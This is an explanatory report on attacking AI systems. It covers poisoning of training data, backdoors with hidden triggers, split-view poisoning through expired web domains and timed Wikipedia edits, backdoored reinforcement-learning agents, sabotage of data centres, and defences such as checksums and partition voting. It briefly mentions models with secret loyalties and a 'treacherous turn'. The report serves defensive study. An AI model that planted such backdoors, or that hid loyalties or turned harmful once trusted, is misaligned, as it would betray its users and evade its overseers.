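# Data poisoning, physical sabotage and slow detection: how large AI systems can be attacked

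## Three ways to attack a large AI system: its data, its machines and its reaction time

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots, speech recognisers and coding assistants learn their behaviour from data. The largest need buildings full of specialised computers to train and run, and they reach their users over networks that other software monitors for faults and intrusions. Attackers can tamper with the data a system learns from. They can damage or disrupt the machines, their power supply or the software that runs them. They can also exploit the time defenders need to notice a problem, report it and respond.

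Security specialists call any part of a system that an attacker can reach an attack surface. This section groups attack surfaces into data, machines and reaction time for convenience, and the grouping is not an established taxonomy. Machine-learning researchers have written mostly about the data and policy analysts about the machines, and no text appears to cover all three together. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, comes closest. It covers poisoned training data and strikes on data centres, but the delay it describes is one that an attacker induces in a network, not a defender's slowness to notice an attack.

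### From training data to a running service

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. The first and by far the largest round of training, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Later, smaller rounds of fine-tuning shape its behaviour, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

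The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A two-month run on 50,000 chips, for example, would take a single chip more than 8,000 years. Each chip works on its own share of the problem, and the chips must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue, which engineers call synchronous training. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and connect them with very fast links, so a single training run fills a data centre.

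A finished model is much easier to move. It is a file of weights that the developer can copy to as many machines as the traffic requires. These machines are usually in a cloud, which is computing capacity that a provider rents out from its own data centres. Cloud providers group their data centres into regions and divide each region into availability zones, each consisting of one or more data centres built to fail independently of the region's other zones. If a machine or a whole zone goes down, the provider can send requests to copies elsewhere. This protects a service against the loss of machines but not against a fault in the weights, because every copy has the same ones.

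### The data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It works because training software treats every item alike, whoever supplied it. If an attacker controls *m* of the *N* items in a dataset, those *m* items count toward the average error that training tries to reduce. The ratio *m*/*N* is the poison rate. Even when this rate is tiny, *m* can be large, because a dataset collected from the web can contain very many documents.

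Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker is after, and this largely decides how hard they are to find. Some attackers want a model that is worse in general. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a survey from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, call this an attack on availability and point out that ordinary testing can reveal it, because accuracy falls. (The term is awkward, as they admit. Availability normally means that a service is up, and here the service is up and its answers are wrong.)

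An attacker may instead target one chosen input, or a small group of inputs. In an example from the same survey, a model misreads stop signs but reads other road signs as accurately as before. Stop signs make up a small part of any test set, so overall accuracy hardly changes. If the target is a single photograph, the test set may not contain it at all. Berghoff and his co-authors also classify targeted poisoning as an attack on availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives it a separate category in its 2025 taxonomy, which Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compare with their own in *Securing AI Systems*. NIST's classification seems better, because the two attacks show up so differently in tests.

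A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. To create one, the attacker adds the trigger to some training items and pairs it with the output he wants. Berghoff and colleagues give the examples of a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, which makes the model report a speed limit of 100, and a special pair of sunglasses, which makes a face-recognition system identify any wearer as one particular person. Poison that lowers general performance pulls the weights away from what the clean data require, but natural images almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the network can fit the poisoned and clean items at once. Its score on a normal test therefore stays the same.

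Any of these attacks may be clean-label, meaning that every poisoned item has a label that looks correct to a human. A person checking the dataset by eye sees a picture of a dog labeled "dog" and notices nothing wrong. Experimenters usually measure poisoning by the attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants when someone tries the attack. This rate means little without the model's accuracy on clean data, because a model that performs visibly badly is unlikely to be deployed.

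*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts poisoning, which only requires an attacker to contribute some training data once, with attacks on a running system, which require access to its inputs. This distinction holds only partly, at best, for backdoors, because someone still has to give the finished model an input containing the trigger.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) sort attacks by their effect on the model. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker. ("Sabotage" alone is broader and means deliberate damage to an AI system's machines, software or training that makes the system fail or perform worse.) Poisoning that lowers general performance is model sabotage, and a backdoor is normally subversion. An attack on one chosen input can be either, depending on whether the error is useful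 to the attacker.

Banerjee and Aarne consider model sabotage relatively easy to detect, since developers measure performance constantly. How easily subversion can be detected depends on its form. An evaluator can find a consistent political slant by asking the model about politics many times, though people will disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor can stay inactive in every test that lacks its trigger. Their most serious case is a model with a secret loyalty, which would pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without any trigger. They think current models lack the abilities this would take but may acquire them in the near future.

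What attackers can do also depends on their access to the training data. Pre-training data come largely from the public internet, so an outsider can plant material there but cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Fine-tuning data are mostly private, so poisoning them generally takes an insider, who can study the filters first and prepare the data to pass them.

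### The machines

An AI system's machines include its chips, the network between them, the buildings with their cooling and power, and the software that keeps a training job running. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes what a state might do to a rival's AI project, in rising order of severity. The state could begin with espionage, then use insiders to tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that wasn't enough, it could mount open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, and in dire circumstances turn to wider hostilities. The paper uses these options to argue for deterrence, on the grounds that no state would race for dominance in AI if it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt. The covert methods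 target both data and machines, and a developer might not know for some time which had been attacked, or whether there had been an attack at all.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes covert and overt state sabotage in a list of open research questions. Its only example of a defence is a data centre in a bunker.

ARI adds that AI data centres depend on electricity grids and fibre links owned by other companies, that most of the data centres keep backup power only for short outages, and that their traffic passes through a small number of exchange points. A site can therefore be put out of service without being damaged. ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, arguing that no single company can defend against threats that cross so many corporate boundaries. Banerjee and Aarne take nearly the opposite view, that market incentives cover availability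 well because providers lose revenue and customers when they have outages. That is persuasive for the outages providers expect in a normal year, but less so for deliberate attacks by a state, which are rare and very expensive to guard against.

There is little technical literature on physical attacks. None of the eleven attack types that Kiribuchi and colleagues catalogued is a physical strike on a building, though two involve the hardware. "Energy-latency" attacks use specially made inputs to make a model use up time and power, and Rowhammer flips bits in a computer's memory by disturbing neighbouring cells. Banerjee and Aarne do not cover attacks on training infrastructure, although they call them quite plausible, especially in an arms race between the United States and China.

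### Reaction time

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack or fault until the defender recognises it. In a distributed defence, where monitoring and response are spread over many machines or sites that must share data, several delays add up. A sensor has to register something odd and report it, a program or a person has to decide what it means, and the decision has to reach every site that needs it.

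In the model from *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of at least one breach depends on the ratio between how fast defenders detect an intruder and how fast the intruder gets past their defences. Small changes in that ratio correspond to exponential changes in the number of attacks.

There is little direct evidence that latency is a weakness of AI defenders. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) measures latency in a system that protects AI agents in web browsers against instructions hidden in web pages. A simple filter on the user's device takes about 0.06 milliseconds on average, and the AI model in the cloud behind it takes about 288. The paper puts the ratio at roughly 17,000, but its own averages give 4,800. The filter removes only 13.1% of inputs before they reach the cloud, so most still wait for the slower layer. That delay is negligible for a human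 analyst but could matter against an attacker that is itself software. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) proposes putting AI detectors on billions of devices, with servers close by, to shorten such delays and avoid a single point of failure. The proposal is speculative, and the paper does not test it.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives a reason to think that distance hurts attackers more than defenders. Defenders can install as much computing power as they can afford right beside the systems they protect. An intruder must either use the computing power he finds on the victim's machines or send data to a distant server, and both risk giving him away. Lohn also worries that AI defenders can themselves be poisoned and manipulated. Wiping a device or shutting down a service is a high-stakes step to delegate to a program that an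 attacker may have tricked. An organisation that keeps a human in the loop for that reason will react more slowly.

For some attacks, detection time is better measured in months than in milliseconds. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding agent through public code, and the developer discovers it nine months later. By then the agent has written nearly all the new code in American companies, and nobody can tell which parts are safe.

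### What AI adds

Banks and online shops also have data centres and monitoring networks, so attacks on these are not unique to AI. Berghoff and colleagues count only two types of attack as specific to AI: poisoning, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets them wrong. They treat the rest as variants of familiar computer security problems. Their 2020 survey mainly concerns image recognition, so it does not cover later attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. But under their distinction, most attacks on machines and most failures of monitoring are still ordinary security problems.

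One way AI may make the ordinary problems worse is through concentration. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed data poisoning among new and unresolved vulnerabilities. They also considered many robots controlled by one AI system on a central server, where one successful attack could make all of them fail together. In their worst case, the server directs autonomous weapons, which might then fire on friendly troops or civilians. They noted that separate robots with identical AI systems have the same weakness if they meet the same stimulus, so spreading the machines out does not remove it. ARI applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, where a handful of companies with largely overlapping training data supply the models on which other firms build. A bug in a popular operating system can also cause widespread trouble, so the difference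 between AI and conventional software seems to be one of degree, except in repairs. A software company can often find and replace the faulty line of code, but a poisoned model has no such line.

Synchronous training is also older than the AI boom, since weather and physics simulations have long tied thousands of processors together. But much more money and time now depend on a single run, in which one slow or faulty part can hold up all the others. According to ARI, losing 0.1% of network traffic can stall a run, but its source is a blog post, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

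The problem most likely to be peculiar to AI is that nobody can read a model's behaviour off its parameters. Even LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, takes images of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, which makes 2 to the power of 6,272 possible inputs. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and a trigger may be anywhere among the rest. A competent reader could look for a suspicious instruction in a conventional program, but Berghoff and colleagues explain that defenders of a neural network essentially have to wait for it to do something wrong.

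Crude interference is easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting weights to zero leaves an obvious mark, that adding noise to them causes a sharp jump in the model's measured error, and that a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, can expose a swapped model. But a checksum can confirm only that the file is the one that training produced, so it cannot reveal anything that poisoned data put there. Data poisoning can therefore also delay the owner's reaction. When an attacker cuts the power to a data centre, its operators know within seconds that something has happened, even if they do not yet know what. The owner of a backdoored model may not find out until someone presents the trigger, and the attacker can usually choose when to do that.

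## Image classification: hidden triggers and poisoned web images

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", and answers with the most probable class. Because every answer is either right or wrong, researchers can measure exactly what poisoned data do to a classifier, and much of what they know about backdoors and clean-label poisoning comes from experiments on pictures. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. Success rates depend heavily on the network and how it was trained, so the researchers' explanations of why poisoning works are probably a better guide to current systems than the rates they measured.

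### BadNets: a stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer chooses the architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers, and the trainer returns a set of weights. The customer then tests the network on pictures withheld from the trainer and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer who wants to plant a backdoor must therefore keep the network accurate on ordinary pictures he hasn't seen. He also can't add a separate trigger detector, because the customer would notice the extra layers, so the detector has to fit into the weights of the network the customer ordered.

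Ordinary training builds such a detector if the data contain the right examples. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a trigger and a false label to each copy, and trained the network on originals and copies together. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misclassify one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack success rate on images with the trigger was at least 99.91%. A poison rate of 10% was enough. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but the network slightly worse on clean digits.

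Gu and colleagues' main experiment used 8,612 American road photographs and a network that finds each sign and classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers labelled stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, trained one network for each trigger, and compared these networks with one trained on unaltered data.

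| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes in the networks with the yellow square and flower triggers. The network with the bomb trigger loses almost three points overall, and its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs falls by twelve points. A customer who checked each class separately might become suspicious, but would need an honestly trained network for comparison, and a customer who paid someone else to do the training is unlikely to have one.

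A sticker also hides part of the sign, which lowers any network's accuracy. Gu and colleagues measured this effect in a variant of the attack where the trigger was meant to cause any wrong answer. On signs with the yellow square, the honest network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy was 1.3%, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoned data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset, but one photograph doesn't show how often it would work from a moving car.

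Inside the backdoored sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These units matter because many developers download a trained network, keep the early layers, which detect shapes and textures, and retrain only the last few for their own task. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of a backdoored American network on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger units by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The trigger still caused errors in the retrained networks, but it no longer produced one chosen answer.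 Retraining on clean data is therefore not a dependable cure if it leaves the early layers alone.

The attacker in *BadNets* has two advantages over an outsider. He runs the training himself, which matters because in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the poisoned data. He can also use false labels, such as stop signs labelled as speed limits, which even someone with no knowledge of machine learning would notice if they looked through the training set.

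### Poison with correct labels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed the need for false labels. Their attacker wants the trained network to misclassify one particular image, the target, but cannot alter that image when the network classifies it. They give the example of a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's messages. The retailer cannot edit those messages, but can add to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation. Whoever labels the data will label the retailer's emails correctly.

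The attack exploits a difference between what a person sees and what the last layer of a network receives. The earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, which describe the picture in terms useful for classification. The last layer draws a boundary through the space of possible features, with one class on each side. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. So the attacker takes a base image *b* from the class he wants the network to answer with, say a frog, and a target image *t*, say an airplane, and computes the poison image *p* as

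*p* = argmin over *x* of [ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖² ]

Here *x* is any candidate image, and "argmin" means the candidate for which the expression in brackets is smallest. The function *f* gives an image's features. The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the target's, which is small when the network can barely tell the two images apart. The second term is the squared pixel-by-pixel distance between the candidate and the base image, which is small when a person would see only the frog. The number *β* weights the second term, so a large *β* keeps the poison looking like the base image, while a small one lets it move closer to the target in feature space.

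A human labeller correctly labels the poisoned image "frog". During training, the network has to place this image on the frog side of the decision boundary, although its features are those of the airplane. This shifts the boundary so that the airplane is also classified as a frog. The airplane is not in the training set, so training does not correct the error.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network someone else had trained, retraining only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. They used 900 pictures of each and added a single poison image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the network always misclassified the target, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on other pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They warn that a perfect success rate is unusual. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training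 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

If all the layers are retrained, one poison image is no longer enough, because the early layers adjust until the poison's features are back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stay where they were. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used many poison images made from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, 50 such images (roughly 0.1% of the training set) made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. When they attacked the 50 airplanes the network was least certain about, the success rate was 70%, compared with 53% for airplanes chosen at random.

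The faint copy also weakens the claim that a person would notice nothing. It is often hard to see at 30% opacity in pictures this small, but it is noticeable at 50%, and someone who saw all the poison images side by side would have a better chance of spotting what they share. The term "clean-label" describes only the label, and whether the image looks innocent depends partly on how carefully someone inspects it.

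This attacker does not need to know the training data, but he needs the network's weights to calculate *f*. That is realistic when a developer starts from a public network. Later work relaxed this requirement. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, produced poison that also worked on networks the attacker could not inspect, and in *MetaPoison* (2020) a clean-label attack succeeded against networks trained from scratch. These results deserve some caution, because *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites evidence that the success of many such attacks depends greatly on the test conditions. It also concludes that they still succeed in many settings.

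### Web images that change after the check

In most of this research, researchers assumed that an attacker could add images to a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found an easy way to add them.

The largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses where images can be found. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. The maintainers don't distribute the images themselves because they would fill several hundred terabytes and copying them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Instead, each user downloads the images from the original sites, possibly years later, when an address may no longer lead to the image that was there when the maintainers collected it.

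Ownership of an address can also change. Website owners pay for their domain names yearly, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put new images at the old addresses. The new owner can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can pick domains whose captions suit his purpose. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different things at the same address.

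They found that lapsed domains had hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. They also checked a newer dataset, COYO-700M, when it came out in August 2022. Even on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect.

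Such an attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset they studied and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

They then tested on their own machines whether so small a share would matter. They used OpenCLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. They trained it on LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced (0.00025% of the dataset), all from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model gave the chosen picture the wrong class that the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject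 a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The rate is 40,000 times lower than the 10% that Gu and colleagues needed for their digits, but this comparison overstates the newer attack's advantage, because making a model misclassify one chosen picture is easier than making it respond to a trigger in any picture. The attacks also differ only modestly in the number of poisoned images, around 6,000 digits against 1,000 photographs.

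It is unclear how well the OpenCLIP result applies to the vision-language models of 2026. In their survey of attacks, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still listed systems that combine data types such as images and text as a direction for future research. They also called for standard benchmarks, without which success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

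Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their method and found none. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset for which they had the original pictures, one domain had changed owners and was serving different images, but these were advertisements. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022, and nothing looked malicious on the few thousand domains that they sampled. The search would have missed an attacker who broke into a site without buying its domain. (Since then some artists have begun to poison their own pictures openly, with a tool called Nightshade.)

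The researchers proposed using checksums, the short fingerprints also used to detect a swapped model file. The dataset's maintainer computes a checksum for each image when collecting it and publishes it with the image's address. The user's software computes the checksum again after downloading the image and discards the image if the two differ. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added checksums after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added the check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

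A changed checksum doesn't prove an attack, because websites routinely compress, crop and resize their images, and each of these edits also changes the checksum. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Requiring a match would discard 62% of the images still available and leave a third of the original dataset. Some fingerprints ignore small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same fingerprint as the original.

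A checksum is also useless if nobody checks the downloaded data against it. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had checksums, although PubFig's maintainers added theirs only after the first release. The researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no checksums.

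As with model files, a matching checksum does not mean that the content is harmless. If an attacker posts a poisoned frog image before the dataset's maintainer records the checksums, the image will pass the check. Checksums therefore stop attackers who buy expired domains and replace the images later, but not clean-label poisoners who post their images before the checksums are recorded.

Other datasets avoid the problem of changing addresses by distributing a snapshot, a fixed copy of the content. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could time edits to Wikipedia so that a snapshot copies them before they are undone. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it, and the program worked through the articles on a predictable schedule. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have put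 false content into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply the volunteers' corrections before releasing it. A five-minute delay would catch about 50% of bad edits and a one-day delay 90%, but this would work only for edits that a human reader recognises as bad.

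### Deep Partition Aggregation: letting separate models vote

All these measures try to keep poison out of the training data. A certified defence is designed to work even if some gets in. It comes with a mathematical proof that up to a certain number of poisoned items, however they are made, cannot change the model's answer to a given input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first such proof for attackers who can add or remove any training images they choose.

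Their method divides the training data into *k* separate parts and trains one model on each. The software assigns each image to a part using a number calculated from that image alone, such as the sum of its pixel values. An inserted image therefore changes only one part and one model. To classify a new picture, all *k* models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

Suppose that there are 250 models, and that 180 vote for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit" and the other 30 for various other classes. The winner leads by 140 votes. In the worst case, one inserted image takes a vote from "stop sign" and gives it to "speed limit", which cuts the lead by two. After 69 insertions the vote is still 111 to 109. A seventieth could make it 110 to 110, and the method settles ties by the order of the classes on the list. The answer is therefore safe against 70 insertions if "stop sign" comes first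 on the list and against 69 if it does not. In general, with *n*₁ votes for the winner and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the guaranteed number is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *e*) / 2, rounded down,

where *e* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Changing an existing image counts as one removal and one insertion, and these may affect two different parts, so the guarantee covers only half as many alterations.

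The proof does not depend on how the attack works, so it holds even for clean-label poison that nobody has invented yet. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. But it assumes that the same data always produces the same model and that the trainer is honest, so it does not protect the customer in *BadNets*, whose trainer is the attacker.

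A lead of 180 to 40 is also much wider than the leads Levine and Feizi usually got from 250 models on photographs. Half of the test images are both correctly classified and safe against the number of insertions or removals shown in the last column below.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
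| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A model can learn something useful from 20 handwritten digits, but photographs are harder. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 pictures, or 20 for each class, and is right only about a third of the time. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but 55.7% is still poor, and five images are only 0.01% of the training set. Using more parts raises the guarantee's upper limit, *k*/2, but it also makes each model less accurate and spreads the votes across more classes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee.

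Levine and Feizi's defence works much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels need to be split up. With 1,000 parts, this version withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at 89.0% accuracy. But people who make clean-label poison or buy lapsed domains alter the images and leave the labels alone, so this version is of little use against them.

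The loss of accuracy was even greater on a larger problem. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 1.28 million reduced-size photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all of them was 52.5% accurate. When the photographs were split into three parts, the vote was 35.9% accurate. With 16 parts it was 18.3% accurate, although 16 parts can guarantee safety against at most eight poisoned images. The loss was smaller on an easier task, in which a model could name 100 classes and only one had to be right. There, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2%.

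Wang and Feizi gave the models for smaller parts narrower layers, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model. Classifying the test set took about six to eight times as long, since every picture has to go through every model. In tests with simple backdoors, the vote also held up against far more poison than the proof covers.

None of these papers tests the method on a very large model, and it seems unlikely to work on one. Guaranteeing protection against the 1,000 images in the OpenCLIP experiment would require splitting the training data into at least 2,000 parts, which would leave each model with about 200,000 of LAION-400M's 400 million pictures. Large models owe much of their ability to the breadth of their data, which these models would lack. The developer would then have to run 2,000 models to answer each question. Voting also requires a fixed list of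 possible answers. Two chatbots can both answer a question well without sharing a sentence, so it isn't obvious what they would vote on. Exact repeatability would also be hard to achieve in a training run spread over tens of thousands of chips.

Larger datasets would help if the number of poisoned items an attacker needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow, as experiments with language models suggest. The same number of parts would then give the same protection, while each part would be larger. But the developer would still have a weaker model than a competitor who trained on all the data at once, and few companies would accept that to guard against an attack they have never seen.

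Better ways of dividing the data may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses* raises the guarantee somewhat by using each image to train several models, in a carefully chosen overlap. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as much as possible from each example. This argument rests on an unproven conjecture. If it is right, major improvements will have to come from models that need fewer examples to learn, because only those can still work well when their data is divided into many parts.

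## Reinforcement learning: agents trained to fail on a signal

Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a fixed collection of labelled pictures, a reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error in an environment, such as a video game or a driving simulator. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, for instance the current picture on the screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's network so that the agent chooses actions that bring more reward over time.

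Because an action may pay off much later, the agent also has to estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on. Most methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor *γ* for each step of delay. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is, on average,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γV*(*s*′)

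where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and *V*(*s*′) is the value of that state.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, the environment produces the data while the agent trains. An attacker therefore has no finished dataset to tamper with, but can alter what the agent observes, the record of its actions or the rewards it receives. Chatbot developers often use a reward learned from human preferences, in which case the people who state those preferences can also poison the training.

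### TrojDRL: a grey square in the corner of the screen

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in agents learning to play five Atari games. The trigger was a grey 3×3-pixel square in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing happens in the game. The researchers added it to 20,000 (0.025%) of the 80 million states that each agent saw in training. When the square was present, they replaced the game's reward with +1 if the agent took the action they had chosen and −1 if it took any other.

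When the researchers gave the +1 reward but left out the −1 penalty, the agent did not learn the backdoor. The training method they attacked judges an action by how much better it is than the average action in the same state, so the target action has to stand out from the alternatives. The attack worked when they spread the 20,000 altered states evenly over the training, but failed when they put them all at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. When they altered a million states, the agent never learned to play Breakout properly, which would have given the attack away.

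The backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was on the screen, and played about as well as ordinary agents when it wasn't. To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues picked a random moment in a game, kept the square on the screen from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The table gives the averages for an attacker who can alter only the screen and the rewards.

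| Game | States until a life is lost, ordinary agent | Same, backdoored agent | Points gained meanwhile, ordinary agent | Same, backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 822 | 27 | 250 | 1 |
| Q*bert | 570 | 35 | 7,890 | 658 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 40 | 220 | 7 |
| Space Invaders | 221 | 140 | 161 | 13 |
| Crazy Climber | 664 | 483 | 13,870 | 0 |

In Breakout, about 20 states pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so the backdoored agent usually misses one of the next balls. In Crazy Climber, it survives almost as long as an ordinary agent but stops scoring. In Space Invaders, survival times vary so much from game to game that the difference means little, although the gap in points is clear.

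The researchers also tried an untargeted attack, which rewards random actions when the square is present. It needed more poisoned states, between 80,000 and 320,000 depending on the game, and did similar damage.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One is a dishonest company that trains the agent for a customer, as in *BadNets*, and can change the states, the rewards and the agent's actions during training. The other has tampered with the simulator in which the customer trains the agent, and can change only the states and rewards. The simulator attacker did nearly as well in most of the games. This is the more worrying result because developers often train agents in simulators that other people wrote.

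But the attacker must still present the trigger, which in a video game means altering the image on the agent's screen. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) argued in *BACKDOORL* that the need to alter observations at will restricts such attacks to simple systems like Atari games, and they turned to games with several agents. The evaluators in TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, had early successes with simple agents but mixed results with groups of agents and with backdoors that produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well for a time and then switches to harmful behaviour.

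Kiourti and colleagues considered three defences that other researchers had designed for image classifiers, and tested two, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse. Clustering and the untested method, spectral signatures, both search the training data for items that produce unusual activity inside the network. A customer who has outsourced the training cannot use either, because the trainer keeps the data. Clustering failed even with the data, because there were too few poisoned states to form their own group. In Kiourti and colleagues' 2019 preprint, it still failed when poisoned states made up 10% of the sample, unless the researchers set the program to look for three groups instead of two. They knew to do this only because they knew which states they had poisoned.

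The preprint also describes why a poisoned agent is harder to repair than a poisoned classifier. A classifier's owner can delete the suspicious pictures and retrain it, but an agent's owner has no list of correct actions to train it on and would have to send it back into an environment that may still be poisoned.

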